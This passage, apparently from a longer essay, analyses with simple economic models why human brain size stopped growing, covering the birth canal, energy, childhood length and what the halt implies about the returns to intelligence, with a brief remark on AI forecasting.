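In the model, "a little more intelligence was not worth much" and "intelligence has diminishing returns" are different claims, though people who discuss the halt often treat them as the same. The first is about the level of B′ at the size where the brain stopped growing, and the second is about whether B′ falls as the brain grows.

The next table compares four possible benefit curves. Its last column gives the total gross gain from doubling brain volume from 1.4 to 2.8 litres, which is the area under the curve between those volumes.

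| Marginal benefit B′ | At 1.4 litres | At 2.8 litres | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.070 |
| 0.07/x | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| 0.05x/1.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| 0.14/x | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.097 |

If biologists established that the brain stopped at 1.4 litres with no binding limit, and that its marginal cost there was 0.05, they could rule out only the curve in the bottom row. That would leave three curves, one with constant returns, one with diminishing returns and one with increasing returns.

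A brain can stop growing even when each additional litre is more useful than the last, if the marginal cost rises faster than the marginal benefit. If C′ is 0.05(x/1.4)², it equals the increasing marginal benefit at 1.4 litres. At 2.8 litres the marginal cost is 0.20 and the marginal benefit only 0.10, so a larger brain would not have been worth having.

In the bottom row, by contrast, returns diminish but doubling the brain still brings a larger gain than it would with constant returns of 0.05, because the curve starts from a higher level. So a forecaster who knows only that returns are diminishing can't tell whether they are small.

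A low marginal benefit also does not mean that the brain as a whole is worth little. A person with no brain would have no offspring, even if an extra cubic centimetre added very little. Extrapolating beyond the human level depends on the shape of the benefit curve above 1.4 litres, and an optimum at 1.4 litres gives at most one point, at the edge of that range.

Friedman describes another kind of diminishing return, in which the benefit of intelligence depends on how many other people have it. He compares intelligence to a giraffe's neck. An eighteen-foot giraffe among twelve-foot giraffes can eat leaves that no other can reach, but the advantage shrinks as tall giraffes become common. Similarly, the more clever people there are, the fewer tasks are left that only a clever person can do.

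Suppose the marginal benefit is 0.07/a, where a is the average brain size of everyone else, and the marginal cost is 0.05. The population settles at an average of 1.4 litres, and halving the cost would double the average, as with the flattening benefit. But one person's brain size has almost no effect on the average, so each additional litre brings that person a benefit of 0.05, equal to its cost, however large the brain. This matches Friedman's conclusion that all the levels of intelligence that exist should have the same reproductive success, which he offers as a reason why people differ in intelligence.

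If much of the benefit of intelligence came from being cleverer than others, returns could diminish for the population as a whole while an exceptional individual still got the full benefit. A record of average brain size could not distinguish the population's returns from the individual's.

### From brain tissue to ability to offspring

Even a complete curve for B would be insufficient for forecasting, because it combines the cognitive return on brain tissue with the fitness return on cognition. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* links the two in a formal model. It assumes that a larger brain can store and manage more useful knowledge, which helps its owner survive or have more offspring, but that a larger brain otherwise reduces fitness.

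Let c be cognitive ability on some scale, let g(x) be the ability that a brain of x litres provides, and let F(c) be the fitness that this ability brings. The marginal benefit of brain tissue is then

B′(x) = g′(x) × F′(c)

Here g′ is the cognitive return on brain tissue, in points of ability per litre, and F′ is the fitness return on cognition, in fitness per point. B′ is the product of the two, so it can fall even if only one of them falls. The table shows two ways to produce the flattening benefit used above. In both, a brain of 1.4 litres has an ability of 140 points.

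| What flattens | g′ at 1.4 and 2.8 litres | F′ at 1.4 and 2.8 litres | B′ at 1.4 and 2.8 litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness return on cognition | 100 and 100 | 0.0005 and 0.00025 | 0.05 and 0.025 |
| Cognitive return on brain tissue | 100 and 50 | 0.0005 and 0.0005 | 0.05 and 0.025 |

In the top row, more tissue continues to add ability at the same rate, but the added ability does less for reproduction. Yudkowsky's forager who can already outwit any deer is an example. Friedman suggests that cleverer people may also be more likely to notice that their own aims conflict with having as many children as possible, and to follow their own aims. Their added ability would then do less for their fitness.

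In the bottom row, ability remains just as useful, but each addition of brain tissue adds less of it than the last. Yudkowsky illustrates this with meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Every bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals therefore take 45 + 9 = 54 units. If a machine makes the buns so that they take no work, 54 units are still only enough for nine meals, because ten hot dogs alone would take 55. Similarly, if one part of the brain improves very little as it grows, making the other parts more efficient may not add much ability.

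Selection on brain size would be the same in both rows, however the cost of tissue changed. The rows differ when ability increases without added tissue. Suppose better wiring raised an ancestor's ability tenfold, from 140 points to 1,400. If F′ continues to equal 0.07/c, as in the top row, fitness rises by about 0.16. If F′ stays at 0.0005, as in the bottom row, fitness rises by 0.63, about four times as much.

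The split in this calculation depends on the scale used to measure ability. If we replace every score in the top row with its logarithm, each additional litre of brain adds less to the new score, while each point is worth the same amount of fitness. This turns diminishing fitness returns into diminishing cognitive returns, although nothing about the people or their children has changed. To tell which step flattened, researchers need a measure of ability whose units are meaningful independently of brain size and fitness, such as the number of plants a forager can identify or the time taken to solve a given problem.

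## The reply that evolution could have loosened the limits

If a birth canal can widen at some price, it does not rule out a larger brain but makes one more expensive. Critics of the argument from the body's limits start from this point. Their reply has four steps:

1. Natural selection could have moved each limit on the brain by changing another part of the body or the life cycle, at some cost in fitness.
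2. Selection makes such a change whenever the gain from a larger brain exceeds that cost.
3. After brains stopped growing, the limits stayed where they were.
4. So a little more brain was worth less to our ancestors than the cheapest available change would have cost.

The fourth step follows if the first three are true. Brain history gives some support to the first step, because brains tripled in size before they stopped growing. Either the limits did not yet constrain brain size during that growth, or selection loosened them.

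### A pelvis that costs 0.09 or 0.06

In the earlier fixed-limit example, with the birth canal as the limit, brain size stops at 1.4 litres. At that size, the marginal benefit is 0.10 and the marginal cost from food and other ordinary demands is 0.02, so the shadow price is 0.08.

Now suppose that widening the pelvis lowers fitness by 0.09 per litre of added room. That loss is greater than the fitness gained from the room, so both the pelvis and the brain stay as they are.

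If widening the pelvis lowers fitness by only 0.06 per litre of added brain, making room for another ten cubic centimetres brings a net gain of 0.0002, so the pelvis widens and the brain grows. If the marginal benefit falls as 0.14/x, where x is brain volume in litres, and the losses per litre stay the same, growth ends where 0.14/x = 0.02 + 0.06, at 1.75 litres.

A biologist has to reason in the opposite direction, from a brain that stopped growing at 1.4 litres to an unknown shadow price. The shadow price can't have been higher than the cost of widening the pelvis, because otherwise the brain would have kept growing. It was therefore at most 0.09 if widening would have cost 0.09, and at most 0.06 if widening would have cost 0.06.

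In the case of the pelvis, both sides of the debate are partly right. The brain would have grown larger if the birth canal hadn't stopped it, but the benefit of the extra room was still smaller than the disadvantages of a wider pelvis. The constraint was real, but the reply limits how much benefit it could have prevented.

There is often more than one way around a limit. Friedman, in *Comments on my Previous Post*, describes childbirth as a three-way conflict between a baby mature enough to survive, a pelvis narrow enough for running and a skull that has to fit through that pelvis. He suggests that humans have compromised on all three. When several changes would each solve the same problem, only the one with the smallest penalty matters. If a wider pelvis carries a penalty of 0.09 but more brain growth after birth carries a penalty of 0.05, the shadow price cannot have been above 0.05.

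Separate limits that bind at the same time have the opposite effect. If the birth canal and the food supply both stop the brain at 1.4 litres, selection has to loosen both before the brain can grow, so the fitness losses from loosening each one add up. If those losses are 0.09 per litre for the pelvis and 0.04 for food, brain growth could have stopped even if a larger brain would have raised fitness by up to 0.13 per litre after subtracting its ordinary drawbacks.

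### Patel's question and Shulman's answer

In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Dwarkesh Patel asks why, if intelligence is so powerful, not every human is as clever as the cleverest. He accepts that hips limit the size of a baby's head, but would expect evolution to have found some way to offset that.

His guest, Carl Shulman, a researcher who advises the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, answers that there was "a pretty close balance between the costs and the benefits" of greater cognitive ability, even in recent history. For most of history, he says, infectious disease killed a very large share of people, so energy spent on the immune system saved lives directly. He adds that there would have been more selection for cleverness if solving a maths puzzle could defeat malaria. People who needed less food were more likely to survive a famine, and a hunter who planned well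 still benefited from the muscle to throw a spear harder. Selection also had to remove new harmful mutations from every system in the body.

This is a good explanation of why selection did not push intelligence higher. But we can infer little about the size of the benefits from a close balance, since costs and benefits can balance at a high level or a low one. To show that the benefits were small, Shulman needs either a direct measure of them or separate evidence that the costs were small. His examples of famine and disease suggest instead that the costs were considerable.

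He also does not conclude that machines would gain little from more intelligence. He points out that people develop AI in an economy with jobs such as software engineering, where performance depends much more on thinking and much less on immune systems and muscles.

### How much a price can hide

The reply shows only that more intelligence would have improved fitness less than loosening the limits would have reduced it. That reduction may have been large, so the benefit of more intelligence was not necessarily modest.

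One standard deviation of brain size is about 0.14 litres. If the least harmful change reduced fitness by 0.09 per litre, a brain one standard deviation larger was worth at most 0.0126 in fitness after its ordinary drawbacks, or about 1.3 percent more offspring. If the change reduced fitness by 2 per litre, the larger brain could have been worth 28 percent more offspring, and the brain would still have stopped at the same size.

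Shulman gives an example of how much a longer learning period can reduce an animal's chance of surviving to reproduce. Suppose a small animal has a 50 percent chance of dying every three months. Its chance of surviving for thirty months is only one in 1,024. A lineage that extended its learning period from three months to thirty would therefore lose out unless each survivor had more than 512 times as many offspring as before. Mice would not evolve great intelligence even if it were extremely useful to those that lived long enough to acquire it. People face much lower risks, but their losses also compound with every year added to childhood.

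Higher intelligence could have disadvantages beyond its demands on skull size, hip width and calories. Friedman compares a very intelligent person to a high-performance sports car, which often needs repair because so many parts have to be exactly right. He suggests that genes for genius might fail badly nine times out of ten. If the failures left no children, such genes would spread only if each genius had more than ten times as many children as an ordinary person. Friedman gives no evidence for such a high failure rate, but any risk of this kind makes higher intelligence less advantageous than anatomy alone would suggest.

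The psychologist Thomas Hills, quoted in APS's *Is this as smart as we get?*, argues that gains in thinking ability are likely to bring new problems, just as a wider pelvis would change how we stand and walk. Some of these trade-offs are between mental abilities. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest that our ancestors may have needed to keep watching for predators and enemies more than they needed to concentrate on one thing for hours, so greater concentration might have made them less likely to survive.

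Trade-offs like this explain why selection did not improve an ability further, but the other ability this would have weakened may matter much less now than it did when humans evolved. Few people today would mind noticing predators more slowly if they could concentrate better.

### Algernon's law and the test for missed improvements

Yudkowsky made a version of the reply in the 1990s, as a warning about attempts to make people cleverer. He called it Algernon's law, after *Flowers for Algernon*, a story in which a mouse and then a man gain extraordinary intelligence from an operation and later lose it. Clark (1996), in *Algernon's Law ?*, quotes his reasoning that if a simple operation could raise intelligence with no downside, the same change would have occurred long ago as a natural mutation.

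In the model, Algernon's law covers changes with a price of zero. If such a change was available and the brain still did not grow, the shadow price was also zero.

Clark objected that evolution has not produced every good design, since it never produced the wheel. Yudkowsky's web page *Algernon's Law* offers a partial answer by describing the brain as both in evolutionary flux and at a local optimum. The brain expanded recently, it argues, but all the major mutations seem to have happened already. These claims are in tension, because useful mutations may still be missing or rare in an organ that has just changed a great deal.

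In a later mailing-list message, *Re: improvement via evolution*, Yudkowsky restricts the law to changes that could easily have arisen over a long period, either as a single mutation or by an obvious series of small steps. He adds that people can do many things that evolution cannot. This version of the law is much easier to defend, but it does not cover every way of making a better brain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned the same idea into a test for proposed improvements to the human body. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, ask of each one why we have not already evolved to be that way. They accept three kinds of answer:

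- *Changed trade-offs.* The improvement was too expensive for our ancestors but is affordable now. Food is plentiful, and caesarean sections partly remove the limit on a newborn's head.
- *Value discordance.* We want something that did not help our ancestors to leave descendants. Contraception is an obvious example.
- *Evolutionary restrictions.* The improvement would have raised our ancestors' fitness, but evolution could not produce it, got stuck before reaching it or had too little time.

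If none of these answers is plausible, they expect the improvement to fail or to have a hidden drawback. For example, if a drug improves mathematical ability and nobody can think how greater ability would ever have reduced fitness, that is a reason to suspect an undiscovered side effect.

Only restrictions on what evolution could produce threaten the reply that it could have loosened the brain's limits. If trade-offs have since changed, or if we value intelligence for more than its effect on reproductive success, the drawbacks of slightly more brain may still have outweighed its benefits for our ancestors. Those two possibilities affect what we can infer about the present. But if evolution was restricted, we may not be able to infer anything from the halt about how much more brain would have benefited our ancestors.

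Some limits come from the materials that living things are made of. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that no animal could evolve a titanium skeleton, diamond tooth enamel or, probably, fast silicon chips to assist its neurons. But they warn that the absence of a particular material does not explain why evolution failed to achieve an effect it could have achieved by other means. For example, the lack of chips may explain why we cannot do a billion calculations a second, but it does not explain why our brains stopped at their present size, because selection could have added neurons.

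Jan Brauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, offers iodine supplements and coffee as counterexamples to the general argument. Iodine is easy to explain, since no mutation can create an element that is missing from the diet. Coffee is harder to explain because a mutation could presumably have made people more alert, which is why Bostrom and Sandberg are cautious about stimulants. Sleep does more than save energy, so sleeping less may have drawbacks even when food is plentiful.

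### When small steps do not pay

Step 2 of the reply assumes that selection can reach any improvement whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. But selection depends only on how a change affects its bearers now, so it can spread a change that leads to no further improvement and eliminate one that would have led to something much better.

Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate this with the appendix, which easily becomes infected and could kill before surgery was available. Having no appendix would probably have raised our ancestors' fitness, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected than a larger one. Each step towards losing it therefore raises the risk of infection, so it remains.

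A brain could be stuck in the same way. In the invented example below, extra tissue brings no benefit until the brain reaches 2.4 litres, when some new ability becomes possible. Each added litre lowers fitness by 0.10, including the fitness lost in moving any limits.

| Brain size (litres) | Gross gain compared with 1.4 litres | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
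| 2.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.40 |

Suppose someone with a 2.4-litre brain would leave 40 percent more offspring than someone with the average 1.4-litre brain, but people with 1.5 litres leave fewer than average. A 2.4-litre brain is seven standard deviations above the average, so nobody has one, and the average stays at 1.4 litres. Someone making the reply would correctly infer that the benefits of a slightly larger brain didn't justify its burdens, even though a much larger brain would have brought benefits several times greater than its burdens.

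The distance to the threshold matters a great deal. If the threshold were at 1.6 litres, about 8 percent of people would already be past it. If the gain there were large enough, those people would have more children, which would raise the average, and selection would carry the whole population across.

Friedman answers the argument that very clever people have trouble fitting in by saying that intelligence can rise in small steps. He accepts that someone with an IQ of 150 might do badly among people who average 100, but he argues that the average will rise as long as an IQ of 115 is an advantage. Once it reaches 115, an IQ of 130 will be the advantage, and so on. He is right about drawbacks that come from being different from one's neighbours, because these shift with the average. His argument does not apply to the example in the table, where the threshold is set by the brain itself and stays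 fixed as the average rises.

He also mentions an idea for a story about intelligent aliens who are marsupials. They believe that only marsupials can evolve intelligence, because a baby born early can finish growing in a pouch, and they are puzzled that they can't find the marsupials who built our skyscrapers. A pouch might be an easy way around the limit set by the birth canal, but only for an animal that already has most of the necessary traits. Our ancestors would have needed many coordinated changes to pregnancy, birth and infant care, and there is no reason to think that each change's benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks.

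Culture may be a real threshold. Shulman notes that other primates discover useful tricks, such as fishing for termites with sticks, and copy them from one another. But they don't teach one another, so they lose discoveries about as fast as they make them. He argues that once hominins gained knowledge faster than they lost it, there was more for a brain to learn, so a larger brain became more useful. Brains could grow before that point because they had other uses, such as remembering who had returned a favour. So evolution can cross a threshold if the steps towards it are useful for some other reason.

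Selection also needs heritable variation of the right kind. Friedman notes that some people are much cleverer than others, so higher than average intelligence is clearly possible. But the genes responsible may have other effects. Bostrom and Sandberg describe a gene variant, APOE ε4, that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the incidence of childhood diarrhoea. Selection acts on the sum of these effects, so it cannot keep the benefit and discard the harm unless other genes evolve that separate them. Bostrom and Sandberg say this usually happens eventually, but can take a long time. The drawbacks of a larger brain may therefore have been greater at first and lessened later.

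A human engineer does not face all these restrictions. Bostrom and colleagues observe that an engineer can start from the desired result, work out all the changes it requires and make them together. In the table's example, the engineer could go straight to 2.4 litres.

### Whether selection had enough time

Even a series of small steps that are each beneficial may take too long. Earlier, the formula 2 ln(N)/s gave 875 generations for a mutation with a 3 percent advantage to spread through a population of 500,000. In the pelvis example, a mutation that made room for ten more cubic centimetres of brain had a net advantage of only 0.02 percent. It would need about 131,000 generations, or 3.3 million years, which is slightly longer than the whole period of hominin brain growth. It would also have only one chance in 2,500 of spreading at all. Yudkowsky argues that if the advantage of every step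 falls a thousandfold, the adaptation does not evolve at all, rather than just evolving more slowly.

This would be a serious problem for the reply if the brain had to wait for one new mutation after another, but selection works much faster on the many existing variants in head and pelvis size. In the pelvis example, the net gain is 0.02 per litre, or 0.0028 per standard deviation of 0.14 litres. With a heritability of 0.5, the breeder's equation gives a response of 0.0014 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, the average brain would grow by one standard deviation in about 700 generations, or 18,000 years.

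The faster figure assumes that enough people inherit both a larger head and a wider pelvis. If the two are inherited separately, many women would have the disadvantages of a wide pelvis without large-headed babies to benefit from it, and many large-headed babies would have mothers with narrow pelvises. Evolution would then be slower. The time needed depends far more on the genetics than on the size of the advantage.

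Bostrom and Sandberg also calculate how long a beneficial mutation takes to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. With a 0.1 percent advantage it takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, and with a 10 percent advantage it takes 92 generations. They call the mutation recessive, meaning that it has an effect only in people who inherit two copies, but their figures fit a mutation that works in a single copy. A recessive mutation would spread far more slowly at first, because hardly anyone would have two copies, and with a 0.1 percent advantage it would need about 10 million generations.

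The ability to digest milk as an adult shows that even a useful trait can take thousands of years to spread. Bostrom and colleagues report that dairy farming has favoured it for 5,000 to 10,000 years, yet only about 35 percent of adults worldwide have it. The share is low partly because most of the world's population did not keep dairy animals for much of that time and so had less to gain from the trait.

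Lack of time better explains why an improvement has not appeared than why brain growth stopped. If selection had favoured larger brains but worked slowly, brains should have kept growing, though perhaps too slowly to show in the fossils. Instead, the brains of living people are smaller on average than those of Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*. Some other change, such as an increase in the drawbacks of a large brain, would have to explain the decline.

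### The bound that remains

With these conditions added, the reply gives an upper limit on what a little more brain was worth to our ancestors. At the size where the brain stopped:

B′ ≤ C′ + K′

Here K′ is the marginal loss of fitness from the least harmful available way around the limit, or the sum of these losses if selection had to move several limits at once. A way around the limit counts as available only if people carried the necessary heritable variation, each small step towards it increased fitness, and selection had time to act.

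The marginal benefit also has a lower limit. If it had been smaller than the ordinary marginal cost, selection would have made the brain shrink. For a brain that stays the same size, the benefit therefore lies between C′ and C′ + K′, which in the example with the expensive pelvis is between 0.02 and 0.11 per litre. The true value in the example, 0.10, is close to the top of this range, but nobody could infer that from the halt alone.

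The range also depends on how sure we are that evolution could have made the change. A forecaster who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that selection could have widened the pelvis at a penalty of 0.09 should be at least 70 percent confident that the marginal benefit was no more than 0.11. If evolution could not have made the change, the halt in intelligence alone sets no upper limit on the benefit.

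If babies could have avoided the birth canal's constraint by doing more of their brain growth after birth, at a disadvantage of 0.03, the upper limit of the range would fall from 0.11 to 0.05. To argue from the halt that more intelligence was of little use to our ancestors, one must therefore show that there was a way to make room for it with little disadvantage and that its ordinary drawbacks were small. The view that the halt reveals almost nothing requires every way of making room to have been very disadvantageous or out of reach.

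## How movable the limits of birth, energy and growth were

A brain 10 percent larger than today's average is about 0.13 litres larger, which is close to one standard deviation. About one living person in six has a brain at least that large. On the averages given earlier, Pleistocene members of our own species passed that size, with brains 13 percent larger than those of living people, and Neanderthals came close, with brains 6 percent larger.

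Therefore, neither the birth canal, the food supply nor the length of childhood can have set a fixed limit at the present average. Pleistocene people may have had bigger bodies, with wider pelvises and larger appetites, but growing a bigger body is one way of moving the limits. It is harder to determine how much a larger brain reduced the number of descendants people had. Nobody has measured this in any human population, but rough estimates are possible, and they can be compared if each assumes the same 10 percent increase.

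### Does a wider pelvis make walking harder?

Washburn's obstetrical dilemma depends on the claim that walking takes more energy when the hip joints are farther apart. When one foot leaves the ground, the body's weight pulls the pelvis down on the unsupported side, and muscles on the outside of the standing hip, the abductors, have to hold it level. *Variability and the form–function framework in evolutionary biomechanics and human locomotion* explains that the usual calculation treats the weight as acting straight down through the body's midline, on a lever half as long as the distance between the hip joints. If the joints are farther apart, the lever is longer and the muscles have to pull harder, which takes more energy.

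Measurements of people walking do not fit this model well. *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012) describes a study of 15 men and women in which hip width explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in the real lever. The ground also pushes sideways on the foot, and the movement of the lower leg changes the forces at the hip, so width alone does not predict them. *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans* (Warrener, Lewton and colleagues, 2015) reports that directly measured energy use did not correlate with hip width in a small sample of American students.

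Dunsworth and colleagues also estimated how much wider the pelvis would have to be for a human baby to be born with a brain 40 percent of adult size, like a newborn chimpanzee's. They assumed a brain of 640 cubic centimetres, instead of the usual 350 to 400, which would make the head less than 3 centimetres wider. Some women's pelvises already differ by that much at the inlet, the upper opening of the birth canal. The estimate overstates the extra width needed, because 640 is 40 percent of 1,600, and few adults have brains that large. With the present adult average of 1,330, the newborn's brain would be 532 cubic centimetres, and a sphere of that volume is only about 1.1 centimetres wider than one of 375.

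If a newborn's brain were 10 percent larger, a head 9 centimetres across would be only about 3 millimetres wider, because the width of a sphere grows with the cube root of its volume.

Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023) give the strongest defence of the dilemma in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*. They think it is too early to dismiss walking as a limit on hip width. In a reanalysis of the measurements from Warrener and colleagues, energy use did rise weakly with hip width among the women. It also rose with hip width in a computer model of 23 women's muscles and bones, even after allowing for weight, height and speed. The students in Warrener's study were recreational runners, a group unlikely to include anyone whose pelvis makes running difficult.

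*Testing the limits* examined pelvises 20 to 40 percent wider than normal. The muscles used more energy, but the increase was within the normal variation between people, and the study concludes that there is no meaningful penalty. This is the wrong comparison for natural selection, because a disadvantage smaller than that variation could still shape the pelvis over time.

Still, walking may not have kept the birth canal narrow, because the canal can widen without moving the hip joints apart. According to *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, female pelvises gain this extra width through smaller heads on the thigh bones and a more slender section of hip bone.

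### Holding up the organs

A better candidate is the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle and connective tissue across the bottom of the pelvis. In an upright animal, it supports the abdominal organs and, during pregnancy, the fetus, which is harder to do when the pelvic opening is wider.

*The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (Xu, Kun and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of seven pelvic traits from X-ray scans of 31,115 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Women with a wider pelvic inlet were more likely to have genital prolapse, in which pelvic organs slip out of place. Their odds rose by a factor of 1.21 for each unit of width. People with larger birth canals also reported walking slightly more slowly, while genes for a narrower canal were associated with more emergency caesareans. The study found no link between pelvic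 shape and the length of pregnancy.

Common genetic variants accounted for 32 to 48 percent of the variation in these traits, so selection had ample heritable variation to act on. It is less clear how much a wider birth canal would have reduced the number of descendants a woman left. Prolapse usually follows a first birth, so it would lower fitness mainly by preventing later ones, and health records from Britons over forty cannot show how many births it prevented among foragers. Grunstra and colleagues argue that pelvic floor disorders, which are often just a serious inconvenience today, were probably very harmful or even deadly in the past.

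The best evidence that the pelvic canal can widen is that it has done so in women. Grunstra and colleagues report that women have larger canals than men in every population studied so far, despite having smaller bodies. Across primates, this difference tends to be greater in species with relatively large newborns. Men's canals stayed narrower, which suggests that a wide canal is a disadvantage to anyone who does not give birth.

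Fossils also suggest that the limit set by birth moved. *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation* compared reconstructed australopithecine pelvises with 131 modern mothers and babies, and found that birth was already a tight fit when adult brains were a third of their present size. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* concludes that australopithecines were probably already born with about the same share of their adult brain size as modern humans. If that share was 30 percent, the newborn's brain has since grown from about 134 cubic centimetres to 400. Treated as a sphere, its diameter has increased from 6.3 centimetres to 9.1. Both studies depend on a handful of damaged pelvises, but if they are right, the birth canal was already tight in australopithecines and later changed enough to let through a head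 nearly 3 centimetres wider.

### A cliff for one baby, a slope for the population

If selection could widen the birth canal, it is puzzling that labour is still obstructed in 3 to 6 percent of births worldwide, mostly because the baby's head or shoulders do not fit. *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues, 2016) explains this with a single variable, D, the size of the newborn minus the size of the mother's birth canal.

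Fitness rises steadily with D as long as D is below zero and the baby fits, because larger newborns survive better and a narrow pelvis has advantages. When D is above zero, the baby gets stuck, and without surgery fitness falls to zero. For any one birth, fitness is therefore highest when the baby fits exactly.

A whole population cannot consist of exact fits. Heads, pelvises and the timing of birth all vary, and the father's genes affect the baby's head but not the mother's pelvis. D therefore follows a bell curve. If its average were zero, half of all babies would be stuck. Instead the average settles below zero, at the point where

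b × (share of babies that fit) = height of the bell curve at D = 0

Here b is the fitness gained for each standard deviation that D rises towards zero, with the fitness of an exact fit set at 1. The left side is the gain to babies that still fit after a slight rise in average D, and the right side is the loss from babies that no longer fit because of that rise. If b is 0.1, the two sides balance when average D is about 1.7 standard deviations below zero, where 4.5 percent of babies do not fit.

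Selection does not eliminate births in which the baby is too large for the mother's pelvis, because smaller babies and wider pelvises across the population would reduce fitness more than preventing these births would increase it.

The birth canal sets a fixed limit for each baby, so the share of babies whose heads are too large to pass through rises steeply as the population's average head size approaches that limit. The figures in the next table follow from the bell-curve distribution of head sizes.

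| Average distance below the edge (standard deviations) | Babies that do not fit | Fitness lost per standard deviation of further approach |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 0.054 |
| 1.7 | 4.5% | 0.094 |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 0.242 |

Suppose one standard deviation of D is a centimetre, which is only a guess because ordinary clinical measurements do not give D. If every newborn's head became 3 millimetres wider and the pelvis stayed the same, the share of babies that do not fit would rise from 4.5 to about 8 percent. That is a large added risk for 10 percent more brain, and a good reason for the extra growth to happen after birth.

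The model also works in reverse, estimating the strength of selection from the rate of failed births. Mitteroecker and colleagues calculate that if 2 to 6 percent of babies do not fit, an increase of one standard deviation in D must raise relative fitness by 6 to 16 percent among those that do fit. In a second version of the model, which includes men because they share genes for head and pelvis size but never die in labour, the same failure rates imply an increase in fitness of only 2 to 7 percent. These figures include every advantage of a big baby or a narrow pelvis, so the part due to brain size could be small.

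They also assume that a birth past the edge reduces fitness to zero. *Reconsidering the developmental origins of adult disease paradigm* attributes about one in seven maternal deaths in Ethiopia to obstructed labour. *Microevolutionary hypothesis of the obesity epidemic*, a speculative paper on another subject, puts maternal deaths before modern obstetrics at around 1 percent of births. Multiplying these figures gives only 1.4 maternal deaths from obstruction per thousand births. Many babies also died and some mothers suffered lasting injuries, but other mothers survived or already had children. If obstruction halved fitness on average, a b of only about 0.05 would produce the same 4.5 percent.

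Birth would be safer if large heads tended to occur with wide pelvises, even if the average size of each stayed the same. Xu and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.22 between adult head width and the width of the pelvic inlet, and they think this partly resolves the dilemma. The effect is probably modest. A mother passes on half her genes, so if both traits have a heritability of 0.5, the correlation between her canal and her baby's head is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.22, or about 0.055. If heads and canals vary equally, that would lower the failure rate from 4.5 to about 4.0 percent.

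Caesarean sections save mothers and babies when the baby does not fit through the birth canal, so the model predicts that heads will become larger relative to birth canals. Mitteroecker and colleagues expect the share of babies that do not fit to rise from 3 percent to 3.6 percent within two generations, or slightly less in the version of the model that includes men. KLI's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from an institute where two of the model's authors work, reports support for this prediction from Swiss births in 1896–1939 and French births in 2011–2013. But diets changed a great deal over that century, and better food can make babies larger without any genetic change.

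### What a pregnant woman can supply

Dunsworth and colleagues favour the rival explanation, that the mother's energy supply determines when birth happens. Most people can sustain energy use of only about 2 to 2.5 times their basal metabolic rate, the rate at rest. Pregnant women reach twice their basal rate by the sixth month and stay there. The fetus's energy demand keeps growing exponentially, and by nine months it threatens to push the mother past what she can sustain. After birth the baby grows more slowly, so its demand rises more slowly too.

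Comparisons with other primates count against the idea that human babies are born early so that they can fit through the pelvis. Human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of a woman's weight, and a human newborn's brain is 47 percent larger than a gorilla newborn's. Human mothers seem to invest more before birth than other apes do.

But Burkart and colleagues point out that mothers reach their highest sustained metabolism while breastfeeding, not during pregnancy. If so, a pregnant woman still has some metabolic capacity left when labour begins. *Take it to the limit* treats the choice between the pelvic and metabolic explanations as unresolved.

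Even if there is a ceiling on the energy a mother can use, it is a multiple of her metabolic rate, which can evolve. Dunsworth and colleagues suggest that selection raised mothers' metabolism so that they could support larger fetuses, and they note that people use more energy each day than orangutans. A faster metabolism needs more food, so this limit is also a burden that grows with the size of the fetus. The limit applies only to growth before birth, and about 70 percent of the adult brain's mass is added later.

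### Thirty kilocalories a day

The brain uses about 20 percent of the energy an adult uses at rest. If its energy use rises in proportion to its size, a brain 10 percent larger adds 2 percent to the resting total, or 30 kilocalories a day for an adult who uses 1,500. A forager who gets 1,000 kilocalories an hour, to take a round number, would have to work less than two minutes longer each day to supply them.

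Children's brains need more energy than adults' brains. At its peak, a child's brain uses glucose at a rate equal to 66 percent of resting metabolism, so a brain 10 percent larger would raise the child's resting energy use by about 6.6 percent. For a child who uses 1,000 kilocalories a day at rest, that is an extra 66 kilocalories a day, most of which other people have to provide.

The same larger brain reduces fitness far more when food is short. If a starving adult's fat would otherwise last 50 days at rest, it would last 49 with the larger brain. If a woman has 500 kilocalories a day to spare for pregnancy and nursing, her own larger brain would use 6 percent of that. If she could not find more food and births fell in proportion, she would have 6 percent fewer children. The loss of fitness therefore lies between almost nothing and about 6 percent, depending on how often food limited births.

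Hominins loosened the energy limit. Kraft et al. (2021) describe human foraging as energy-intensive and risky but with high returns, and argue that it became possible only with more cooperation, food sharing between generations and a division of labour. A more capable brain may also have helped hominins find some of the extra food it needed.

### One more year before having children

Forager children depend on others for food about eight years longer than chimpanzees do, and the adult human brain is 925 cubic centimetres larger than the chimpanzee brain. If the length of dependence rises linearly with brain size, a human brain 10 percent larger would add slightly more than one year. This estimate is crude, because children also need time to learn to forage, whatever the size of their brains.

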